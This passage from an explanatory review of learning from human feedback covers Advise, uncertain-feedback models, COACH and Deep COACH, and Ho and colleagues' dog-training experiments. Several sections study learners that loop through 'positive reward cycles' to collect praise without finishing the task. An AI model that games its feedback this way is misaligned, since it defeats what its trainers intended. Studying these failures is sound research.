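Advise had the clearest lead when feedback was perfect. With nearly random feedback, it did about as well as an agent with no trainer, while all three other methods did worse than that in Pac-Man. Reward shaping also caused the loops that the first view predicts. In Frogger, any press worth more than 1 point could trap the agent in a loop, so the researchers kept the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost drove it away.

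Advise had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When Griffith and colleagues gave Advise a wrong value, the effect depended on the direction of the error. With a true C of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warned that overestimating C can lock in a bad policy when feedback is rare.

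The simulated trainer also behaved exactly as the formula assumes. It responded immediately, its errors were independent, and it counted only one action as right in each situation.

### Tests with people

Cederborg and colleagues replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers from a university campus. Each watched recorded games of Pac-Man, which the experimenters had played, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. A learning agent then played 1,000 games using the recorded judgements, with C set to 0.7.

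On the first board, agents without a teacher averaged 426 points per game over the whole learning period. Agents with a simulated teacher averaged 444, and agents with human teachers averaged 462. On the second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to provide worse data than the simulated teacher, which based its feedback on a policy that always won. But that policy included only one way to win, so the simulated teacher marked other winning moves as bad. People seem to have approved of several good strategies.

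This is evidence that untrained people can give Advise usable labels. It doesn't show how well the method works in live training, because the volunteers judged a fixed recording. They never saw the agent respond to a press, so they had no reason to change how they pressed as it improved.

### Trainers who are unsure which action is best

Advise treats a wrong label as a mistake by a trainer who knows the right action, but often the trainer doesn't know it. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) gives the example of poker, where a poor move sometimes wins a large pot and a trainer may well praise it.

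Their model assumes that the trainer prefers one action but tends to be lenient towards actions close to it. The probability of praise for action a is

μ₊ × e^(−(a − λ)² / 2σ²)

where λ is the preferred action, μ₊ is the probability of praise for that action, and σ sets how quickly praise falls off with distance. The probability of criticism rises with distance in a matching way, and whatever remains is the probability of no feedback. Suppose the actions are brightness levels for a lamp, μ₊ is 0.9 and σ is 1. The preferred level gets praise 90% of the time, a level one step away 55%, and a level two steps away 12%. Praise for a level therefore suggests that the preferred one is nearby, even if it is not that level exactly.

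The algorithm finds the preferred action that best fits all the feedback so far, averaging over the possible values of μ₊ and its counterpart for criticism. It then adjusts σ to match how sharply this trainer's praise falls off, and repeats both steps as more feedback arrives.

He and colleagues ran two studies with 40 people each. In one, participants trained a virtual dog to go where a rat was likely to appear. In the other, they taught a real lamp which of ten brightness levels they liked for reading, watching videos and talking. The lamp needed about 6.0 attempts per situation with the new model. An earlier Bayesian learner, which assumed that people praise only the best action, needed 8.2. An algorithm that treated presses as rewards needed 14.7, though it was also designed to keep trying less-tested options, which probably explains part of the gap. Participants who set the brightness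 directly needed 7.9 attempts, because they tended to overshoot from too bright to very dark.

The dog study gave the same ranking of the three learning algorithms. In simulations, the new model still performed best when the trainers did not follow its formula, as long as the best action was the most likely to get praise and the least likely to get criticism.

The model needs a meaningful distance between actions. Brightness levels have one, but it is hard to say whether waiting in the aisle is closer to stepping left or to stepping right.

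### When several actions are acceptable

The formula for P(right) applies to each action separately, so several actions can be right at once. Cederborg and colleagues used it in this form. Griffith and colleagues ran their tests with a stricter version, in which exactly one action is right in each situation. Each action gets a weight of (C/(1 − C))^Δ, and the agent rescales the weights to add up to 1. A "good" for one action therefore lowers the probability that any other action is right, so the agent learns more from each press.

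Suppose the robot can step left, step right or wait, C is 0.8, and stepping right has a Δ of 2. The weights are 16 for stepping right and 1 for each of the others, so the probability of stepping right is 0.89. If the person then gives waiting the same net praise, stepping right and waiting each have a probability of 0.48. Griffith's team made a similar point in their reply to the reviewers on NeurIPS's page, where they said that labelling several actions as correct still makes them all more likely than the incorrect ones, but more slowly.

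An agent that alternates between two winning moves in Pac-Man loses nothing, but a robot in the aisle that waits half the time and steps right the other half is hard to predict, even though the person approved of both actions. The person needs the robot to choose the same action every time, and can't communicate that with a press about a single action.

### When the right side depends on the person

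The aisle is a more serious problem because the correct side depends on which side the person takes. Suppose the person steps right 8 times in 10 and presses "good" after every pass and "bad" after every block. If the robot always steps right, it gets eight "good" presses and two "bad" in every ten meetings. Advise would model this person as a trainer with a consistency of 0.8, although the person has graded every meeting accurately. If the person chose sides at random, the presses would appear to carry no information.

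After 50 meetings, Δ for stepping right is about 30. Then the person changes habits and steps right only 3 times in 10. Each meeting now lowers Δ by 0.4 on average, so Δ takes about 75 more meetings to return to 0. Until then, the robot keeps choosing the wrong side because the old presses still count in full. The designer could make old presses count less over time, but then the robot would also forget what it had learned from a satisfied person who no longer presses.

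A better reply is to include the person's move in the situation. Griffith and colleagues did something similar in Pac-Man, where the state included the ghost's position and direction, so the same move could be correct with the ghost on one side and wrong with it on the other. The robot can keep one count for when the person steps right and another for when they step left. Suppose the first count gives a probability of 0.94 that the robot should step right, and the second gives 0.06.

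Because the robot and the person move at once, the robot still has to predict the person's choice. If it predicts that the person will step right 3 times in 10, its own step right is correct with probability 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 0.32, so it should go left. It can change sides as soon as its prediction changes, without a new button press. Counting this way also makes some misplaced blame harmless. When the person steps left by mistake and presses "bad", the robot records only that stepping right is wrong when the person goes left, which is true.

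But every extra detail multiplies the number of situations, and the trainer has to give feedback on each one separately. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars, the game had 33,360 states. Advise still helped, but the trainer was simulated and responded to half of all actions over 50,000 games. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to estimate which actions are right in situations the trainer has never labelled. In their simulations, it matched or beat the alternatives on average.

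These experiments don't fully test the reply, because a ghost or a car doesn't learn from the agent's moves. With a human partner, the forecast has to change as the partner learns from those moves.

### Learning how far to trust the trainer

The agent can estimate C instead of fixing it in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) describes a way to do this in two alternating steps. The agent uses its current C to work out which actions are probably right, then re-estimates C from how often the trainer's feedback agrees with those probabilities. If the trainer has pressed "good" three times and "bad" once for an action that has a 0.94 probability of being right, the new estimate of C is (0.94 × 3 + 0.06 × 1)/4 = 0.72. The agent repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing, and averages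 over the situations it meets.

In a simulated Pac-Man game with eight trainers whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates of C converged on the true values. A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the labels. When Yamagata and colleagues instead fixed C at 0.8 for every trainer, the unreliable trainers badly damaged learning.

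Estimating the trainer's reliability requires something to check the feedback against, which here was the task reward. With two actions and no task reward, a reliable trainer who wants the robot on the right gives the same feedback as a contrary one who wants it on the left. In the aisle, a robot that ignores which way the person stepped will also attribute blocked meetings to bad labelling and trust an accurate trainer less.

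*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) describes using policy shaping to bias an agent's exploration. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extended Advise so that the agent estimates the reliability of several trainers and asks for feedback only on the actions it is least sure about. They tested it on insulin dosing in a medical simulator. A virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 89% with feedback on those the agent was least sure about.

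However, choosing the questions this way barely helped in a taxi game with many good routes. Erskine and colleagues suggest that an agent may be unsure between two actions because both are good, so the answer hardly matters. They also found that the agent did worse when it had to estimate C than when it knew C. All the trainers were simulated, as in the 2013 tests.

### Trainers who raise their standards

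Another reviewer of the 2013 paper asked how Advise would handle feedback that changes systematically, a problem that a better estimate of C would not solve. For example, to teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. At each stage the trainer deliberately stops rewarding what earned a reward before.

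Griffith's team answered that early praise would lead the agent to explore the right area, and that the agent would learn from its own experience of the task once the praise stopped. That works if the task provides a reward to learn from. Without one, the trainer's ten early presses for approaching the chain leave Δ at 10, and later silence doesn't reduce it. The trainer stopped praising the rat because it can already do that, but the count of presses doesn't record what the rat could do at the time of each press.

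## The third view: feedback judges an action against the agent's current behaviour

The trainer praises the rat for coming near the chain on the first day, and stops once the rat can do better. A fixed reward gives approaching the chain the same value however skilled the rat becomes. A fixed label marks approaching as either right or wrong, so the trainer's later change in feedback looks like an error. On the third view, the trainer compares each action with what the learner usually does, and the advantage, A = Q − V, measures the difference.

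MacGlashan and colleagues base their case partly on how behaviour analysts teach trainers to give feedback. Trainers learn to praise a good action less as it becomes routine, and to vary the strength of feedback with the size of an improvement or lapse. They also learn to praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and to criticise it later. Feedback equal to the advantage follows all these rules.

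Suppose ignoring the chain is worth 0, approaching it 1 and pulling it 2. While the rat almost always ignores the chain, V is about 0, so the advantage of approaching is about +1. Once the rat almost always pulls the chain, V is about 2, so the advantage of approaching is about −1. The advantage of pulling falls from about +2 to about 0 over the same period. No single number or label for approaching could produce both the early praise and the later criticism.

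The case with two actions, worth 1 and 0, shows how praise fades:

| Chance of choosing the good action | V | Advantage of the good action | Advantage of the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

An agent that chooses well half the time gets clear praise for a good choice. When it chooses well 95% of the time, a good choice gets almost no praise, while a bad choice, which used to deserve mild criticism, now deserves nearly the strongest. The trainer can therefore stop giving feedback once the agent behaves well, without announcing that training is over.

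### How COACH works

In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues turned this view into an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. It stores the policy as a set of numbers, θ, which each press changes directly. It neither learns to predict the trainer's feedback, as TAMER does, nor counts presses, as Advise does.

COACH relies on the policy-gradient theorem, a result from 1999 about how to improve a policy in small steps. If J is the discounted reward the agent can expect in total, the change to θ that raises J fastest is in the direction

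∇J(θ) = E[Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. E is an average over the states the agent meets and the actions it takes there, with later states discounted. In words, the agent should make each action more likely in proportion to its value.

Subtracting the same amount from every action's Q in a state leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing all the actions up or down equally has no overall effect. If the amount is V, the formula becomes

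∇J(θ) = E[A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

In a standard actor-critic algorithm, the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a second program that estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. COACH has no such program. It uses the person's feedback, f, in place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

If f equals the advantage on average, these updates improve the policy on average. The policy then converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

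For example, suppose each of the two actions has a preference score, and an action's probability is proportional to e^score. When the agent takes an action that has probability p, feedback f raises that action's score by αf(1 − p) and lowers the other's by the same amount. Both scores start at 0, and α is 1. If the agent takes the good action and the trainer gives +0.5, the scores become +0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of the good action rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

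Once the agent makes the good choice with probability 0.95, that choice earns +0.05 and raises the probability only to 0.9502. A mistake earns −0.95 and raises the probability of the good choice to 0.99. By this stage, the agent learns mostly from criticism of its rare mistakes.

A live trainer reacts late and comments only now and then, so the real-time version of COACH does the following at each step:

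1. It looks back d steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and finds the state and action from that moment.
2. It updates a running record, the *eligibility trace*: e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s). The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions lose credit. At λ = 0.9, an action one step earlier gets 90% of the credit, and one two steps earlier gets 81%.
3. It adds up any feedback that has just arrived and changes the policy: θ ← θ + αfe.

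Without feedback, f is zero and the policy does not change. So when the satisfied person in the aisle stops pressing, the robot keeps stepping right.

### Does the same step earn different feedback?

Researchers had noticed that trainers gave less feedback as training went on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several reports of this, including *How humans teach agents* by Knox, Glass and colleagues, but point out that tired trainers would also give less feedback. So they tested whether people's feedback on the same action depended on the learner's history.

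They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The participants first learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step the dog took, participants moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and +50, for strong praise.

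Each participant saw two runs at one of these levels, followed by a third run that was always alright. The dog's behaviour was programmed in advance, so the feedback could not affect it. The comparison used the feedback for the first step of the third run.

| The dog's first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback | What the advantage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Praise |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
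| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Criticism |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the step, while the other two groups criticised it. Both differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the learner's history can change whether feedback is positive or negative. The paper does not give the number of participants.

The results fit the advantage less well in other respects. A dog that had always been alright was neither improving nor getting worse, yet it received clear criticism. It should also have received less criticism than a dog that had got worse, but its average feedback was lower, though not significantly. A trainer with a fixed standard, who criticises anything short of the best route, would produce both averages. Only the praise for the formerly bad dog requires a standard that depends on past behaviour.

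Some later methods measure the advantage from a fixed standard of this kind. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), "good" means an action is no worse than the one the agent currently rates best, so its advantage is 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) applies a similar idea to comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, and measures each action against the best possible policy. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, their advantages on that scale are always 0 and −1, however well the agent behaves. In the dog experiment, this version would predict criticism in all three groups. It fits the group that saw an alright dog better than COACH's version does, but it cannot explain why people praised improvement.

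### Tests with computed feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues next compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another on the same edge. Reaching the goal was worth +5, and each of the six squares directly between the two corners was worth −1, so the agent needed to go round them.

A program gave one of three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was only those points. Action feedback added +1 for every step that matched an optimal route. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times and recorded the median number of steps to the goal.

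| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable at λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Fell into positive reward cycles | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Improvement | Mostly poor, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH also worked with action feedback, so it doesn't always need a trainer whose standards rise with the agent's skill. But the improvement feedback came from a program that had access to the agent's exact policy and the true value of every action, while a person has to estimate both by watching the agent.

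### Training a real robot

For a physical test, the researchers used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose one of five actions, such as moving forward or turning. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The software matched each press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier.

COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple responses to a pink ball: following it, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing away when it was near. The other two combined separate lessons. In one, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away on reaching it, then learned the same for a cylinder. With both objects present, it went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave a single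 reward of +4. The reward was applied using a trace with λ = 0.9999, which gives about 70% credit to an action two minutes old, so it could reinforce the robot's whole path to the cylinder.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the combined ones. It also tended to forget earlier lessons, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case to show why. They rewarded the robot with many rapid presses for staying still when it saw the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

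TAMER treats a press as an example of the feedback to expect. Suppose it predicted 6 for staying and 4 for moving. A reward of 1 for staying is below the prediction, and if it lowers that prediction to 3.5, moving becomes the better choice. In COACH, a positive press makes the action it refers to more likely, however small its value.

The trials show that COACH can work with a fast robot and imperfect vision. But the only trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it expects, so the trials are not evidence that untrained people would succeed with it.

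### Deep COACH and later work

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to neural networks. Its agent, Deep COACH, worked from raw images in the video game Minecraft. One network first learned to compress 10,000 images of the room, so only a small second network had to learn from the trainer. The agent also stored each piece of feedback with up to ten of the steps before it, and learned from these records repeatedly.

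Two of the paper's authors trained the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses. Most of the early feedback was negative, and the trainers almost stopped pressing once the agent behaved correctly. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it often stopped while patrolling. There were five runs of the first task and three of the second, and the trainers understood the theory, so the drop in their feedback is weak evidence about people in general.

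The original COACH failed in Minecraft. Sometimes it settled so firmly on one action that no amount of feedback could change its behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues suspected that the cause was the direct mapping from complex images to a few actions, but the learning rule also responds more slowly to criticism as one action becomes more probable. If the robot in the aisle steps right 99 times in 100 and the person now wants it on the left, a "bad" worth −1 changes each preference score by only 0.01 at α = 1. The person would need to criticise about 50 steps to the right before the robot was equally likely to go left, unless it tried the left sooner. Deep COACH counters this with *entropy regularisation*, an extra term that keeps the probabilities from becoming too one-sided.

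Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, although the theory requires it to choose actions at random according to their probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues did this because a trainer cannot easily judge an agent that keeps switching between actions. But the trainer then cannot see how strongly the agent favours an action, since a probability of 51% looks the same as one of 99%.

Reusing old presses causes another difficulty. The trainer pressed "good" for approaching the chain when the rat was a beginner, but the rat may since have learned to pull it, so the judgement may be out of date. Deep COACH gives a stored press less weight if the agent has become less likely to take that action, but still counts the press as praise.

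Arumugam and colleagues left a study with non-experts to future work. In *CREW* (2024), a platform for research on human-AI teams, 50 people trained agents in real time with an extension of Deep TAMER. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review still cites the 2017 study as the evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy. The review also extends the idea to automatic rewards, arguing that any signal measured against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

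### If praise never fades to zero

For any policy, the advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. In the two-action example, when the agent takes the better action 95% of the time, 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0. If feedback matched these advantages, it would average to zero too, but many trainers, including most of Knox and Stone's, praise more than they criticise. Other experiments have found that praise faded without vanishing in a dog-training game, and that feedback grew more frequent over training.

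Extra praise can be harmless. COACH's basic rule allows feedback to differ from Q by any amount, as long as that amount is the same for every action in a state. If a generous trainer gives 2 for the good action and 1 for the bad one, the average update is the same as with exact advantages, because only the difference of 1 matters.

Individual updates can still mislead the agent, because praise for a bad choice makes it more likely to repeat that choice. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this case with the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the agent takes an unlikely action. Depending on the learning rate, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 simulated runs settled on the worse action. They also proved that the ordinary policy gradient, which COACH's basic rule follows, converges to the better of two actions. *The Role of Baselines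 in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting V can ensure convergence for the natural gradient too, and praise that fades as V rises already includes this subtraction.

The TurtleBot used another variant, which adds feedback directly to the preference score of the chosen action. With this rule, extra praise does not cancel out. Suppose the agent chooses the good action only 5% of the time and the trainer again gives 2 and 1. On average, each choice raises the good action's score by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 and the bad action's by 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the agent's preference for the bad action grows. With exact advantages, the good action's score would rise by 0.0475 and the bad action's would fall by the same amount.

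Traces can also cause the same loops that trapped reward-maximising agents. A trace gives an action credit for the feedback that follows it, discounted by λ, just as a reward-maximising agent counts future reward discounted by γ. If feedback equals the advantage, the later feedback averages zero and does no harm. But with the trainer's feedback from the charging-dock example and λ = 0.95, looping receives a credit of 4.6 and docking only 1. COACH avoided this problem in the simulated test with action feedback because it ran without a trace.

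Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked how COACH would behave if trainers gave other kinds of feedback. They concluded that the original algorithm should converge with advantage feedback, but can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives task rewards or marks each action right or wrong. This happens because COACH gives early and late decisions in an episode equal weight, as if γ were 1. Their corrected version, E-COACH, discounts later updates, and they proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback.

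The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that the feedback continues forever, but in the dock example the episode ends on arrival. If a trainer gave 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, looping would be worth 4.7 and docking 1 at γ = 0.9, so E-COACH would also have an incentive to loop.

If praise stays the same, the agent may also fail to learn which of two good actions is better. Suppose the rat's trainer always presses "good", worth +1, for both approaching the chain and pulling it. COACH then doesn't favour pulling over approaching, and the rat may settle for approaching. A trainer with only two buttons can avoid this by pressing "bad" for approaching once the rat has begun to pull, but must notice when the pulling begins.

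People may find this difficult. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent in a grid game over five rounds and then judged whether each update had helped. They tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make it worse. They judged more accurately after watching the old and new policies side by side in a situation where their scores differed most. The participants named the action they preferred, so the study doesn't test button presses directly. But a trainer who overestimates the agent's progress would raise the standard too soon and withhold praise from steps that are still improvements.

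Policy-dependence is also unlikely to explain all the inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen found, because some scores contradicted each other within a single stretch of play, when the agent's policy probably changed little.

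## Whether people reward the learner or inform it

To choose among the three learning rules, an engineer needs to know how people use praise and criticism. An agent can safely maximise feedback that trainers design as incentives, but if trainers use feedback to tell the learner which actions are right, an agent that maximises it may learn something they never intended. In 2019, Ho and colleagues ran a series of online experiments with virtual dogs and children to test which way people use feedback.

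Rewarding the learner and informing it look the same in many situations. When the learner has only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, a treat for the right lever works both as an incentive and as a message. A single meeting in the aisle doesn't distinguish the two either. Ho and colleagues therefore needed a task with several steps, in which a learner could return to where it had been.

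### The path and the garden

The task takes place on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left, and the participant has to teach it to reach a house at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, which the dog must stay out of. The correct route is two steps up and then two steps right. The first three steps follow a path, and the last enters the house.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog can take the first three steps of the path, step down into the garden, step down again, and then go left to the start. The two downward moves are wrong, but the other four are correct, including the last, which takes the dog out of the garden. Each lap therefore earns +2, making this a positive reward cycle like the one at the charging dock.

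If the dog reads feedback as messages, all six responses are accurate and the loop does no harm. A trainer setting incentives would have to remove the loop by praising the path less or punishing the detour more. Ho and colleagues reasoned that people who create such loops and leave them in place are not designing incentives.

### Feedback on single moves

The first experiment involved no learning. Each participant saw 24 dogs of different colours make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. Participants responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through "Bad dog", doing nothing and "Good dog!" to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues analysed the responses of 39 people.

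A loop with a positive total would mean little if the participant thought one scolding outweighed several praises. The researchers therefore asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to none. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises. A loop through the garden counted as a positive cycle only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would gain from it. Walking back and forth on the path counted if the participant had rewarded both directions. By this measure, 36 of the 39 knowingly produced at least one positive cycle.

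The six-step lap earned +1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues also calculated how a reward-maximising dog would behave given each person's feedback, using a discount factor of 0.99. The dog ended up in a loop for 38 of the 39 people.

Knox and Stone had linked loops to trainers who praise more than they criticise. These participants' feedback averaged −0.03 over all the moves, so they did not praise more than they criticised. Their feedback still created loops, because a dog can choose a lap that earns more praise than criticism. A trainer therefore can't prevent loops just by criticising as much as they praise.

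The participants fell into two large groups and a few small ones. Fifteen people mostly praised correct moves and criticised wrong ones, as the second view predicts. Another 16 praised any move onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, and criticised moves onto garden tiles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on the same data by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one person whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

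Neither hypothesis predicted the group that praised permitted places. Of its 16 members, 11 mentioned the house when describing what they had to teach, so most had understood the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that the group may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or expected it to recognise paths and gardens as kinds of place. This group's feedback would mislead a learner that used the particular rule in Advise, so the experiment is better evidence against the view that people use feedback as an incentive than for that rule.

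The slider arguably mixed two kinds of feedback, since shocks and treats look like incentives while scolding and praise look like messages. In a second version, 40 people used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 used a purely verbal one (harsh scold, scold, praise, strong praise). Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group, and the average ratings did not differ detectably, so people apparently used physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

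### Does praise fade once the dog has learned?

A trainer might praise generously at first and cut back once the dog knows the route, which would eventually remove the dog's incentive to repeat a loop for praise. To test this, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog over several days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the participants did, but they believed it was responding to them. The researchers also promised a bonus based on how well the dog later performed alone.

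In the first version, with 37 people, the dog followed the route perfectly on days 6 and 7, then walked the six-step lap on day 8. The lap still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

The second version, with 41 people, had seven perfect days. Praise for the three steps before the house fell by about 0.05 a day, but on day 12 it still averaged about 0.43, just under the "Good dog!" mark at 0.5. The dog also walked the lap that day and received +0.19 for it, which was not significantly different from zero.

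That last number weakens the case against incentives, since trainers had almost removed the one loop the experiment measured. Ho and colleagues reply that other loops may have remained, and that trainers trying to remove the measured loop could have done so much sooner by cutting praise quickly. A reward-maximising dog would probably also have found the loop in the early days, when praise was higher, so it might never have had a perfect week.

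The fading of praise is also a problem for the second view, because a correct step is still correct when the learner repeats it. The third view predicts the fading, but it also predicts that praise will fall to zero.

The participants did have some of the knowledge that the third view requires. Their daily ratings of the dog's ability followed its true ability closely, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two versions. They were less accurate about how much the dog had improved since the day before (0.44 and 0.49).

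### Training dogs that respond

In the third set of experiments, the dogs learned from the feedback. Ho and colleagues assigned each of 180 people to train one of six learning programs for ten days of up to ten steps each. Participants gave feedback by choosing among five buttons, which ranged from a shock to a biscuit.

Two of the programs were action-signalling learners. One started by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1.

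The other four programs maximised reward. Two were *model-free* programs, which learned the value of each move by trial and error. Two were *model-based* programs, which had the map and could plan a route to the most reward. One program of each type started with neutral estimates of reward, and the other started with optimistic ones, which predicted high reward for untried moves.

People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they taught the complete task only to the action-signalling ones. The reward-maximising programs kept collecting praise on the path instead of entering the house. Model-based programs did worse than model-free ones, and optimistic programs did worse than neutral ones, even though planning and optimism normally help an agent find more reward.

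The dogs in this experiment made a random move about one time in five, which could have confused the trainers. Another 180 people therefore trained dogs that always made their currently preferred move. A further 180 people trained a virtual four-year-old, Alex, to cross a wooden floor to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. In both experiments, people again had more success with the action-signalling learners.

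The trainers could see their dogs looping, so they could have changed their approach. But people did not give less praise for steps along the path when the learner was a reward-maximiser in any of the three experiments. In the first, they gave model-based dogs slightly more praise than model-free ones, about 0.05 more on a scale from −1 to +1. In the second, they gave reward-maximising dogs slightly more praise than the others for steps close to the house.

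This may not conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, in which people who trained far-sighted robots gave more criticism than praise, because the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total praise with total criticism, while Ho and colleagues looked only at feedback for correct steps. A trainer who always praises right moves and criticises wrong ones will criticise a looping agent more often because it makes more wrong moves. Knox and Stone's totals could therefore have shifted without trainers changing their strategy.

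### A simulated trainer who uses incentives

Ho and colleagues also wrote simulated trainers to check that every program could learn the task. One gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, a moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backwards, and nothing for correct steps along the way. All six programs learned the route from it, including the action-signalling ones. Another trainer praised each correct step and criticised everything else, and it worked mainly with the action-signalling programs.

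The reward view therefore fails with typical trainers, though it could work in principle. Ho and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that suitable feedback exists but is very hard to work out during training. According to the 2019 paper, even people who understand reinforcement learning often create cycles by mistake. Telling trainers to save their rewards for the end might help, but the experiments did not test this.

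The game also put reward-maximisers at a disadvantage by ending the day when the dog entered the house, just as Knox and Stone's first maze ended the run when the robot reached the water. If entering the house started a new run instead, a dog that kept going home would get +1 at every step from a trainer who gave +1 for right moves and −1 for wrong ones, which is more than it could get from any loop with a mistake in it. But with a trainer who praised every path tile, the dog would earn as much by walking back and forth as by going home, unless entering the house earned something extra.

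Unlike COACH, none of the six programs used feedback as an advantage. The experiments therefore show that people teach an action-signalling learner better than a far-sighted reward-maximiser, but they don't show whether people would teach a COACH agent better still. MacGlashan and colleagues agree with Ho and colleagues that treating feedback as reward often creates cycles. They also class TAMER and policy shaping as methods that treat feedback as a comment on behaviour, even though TAMER predicts a numerical reward.

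### A task that favoured the short-sighted learner

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that at first seems to contradict the 2019 study. Ho and Austerweil, who had worked on the earlier experiments, also worked on this one.

Participants had to teach a dog to go right from each of four tiles in a row, toward the door of its home. The dog started on the rightmost tile, beside the door, so they first had to get it to walk left, away from home, and then reverse that lesson on the way back. A display showed the dog's current preference on each tile. The 749 people included in the analysis each trained three dogs, for at most 40 steps per dog.

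| Learner | Dogs that learned the full task |
|---|---|
| Reward learner, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward learner, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Reward learner, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Reward learner, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, adds up all feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signalling, averages all feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the display, one of which showed the effect of a response before the participant gave it. This preview did not significantly change the success rate.

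As in the earlier studies, people had trouble with the far-sighted reward learner. But they also did poorly with both action-signalling learners. They did much better with a reward learner that considered only the next response. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and easy to control from one moment to the next.

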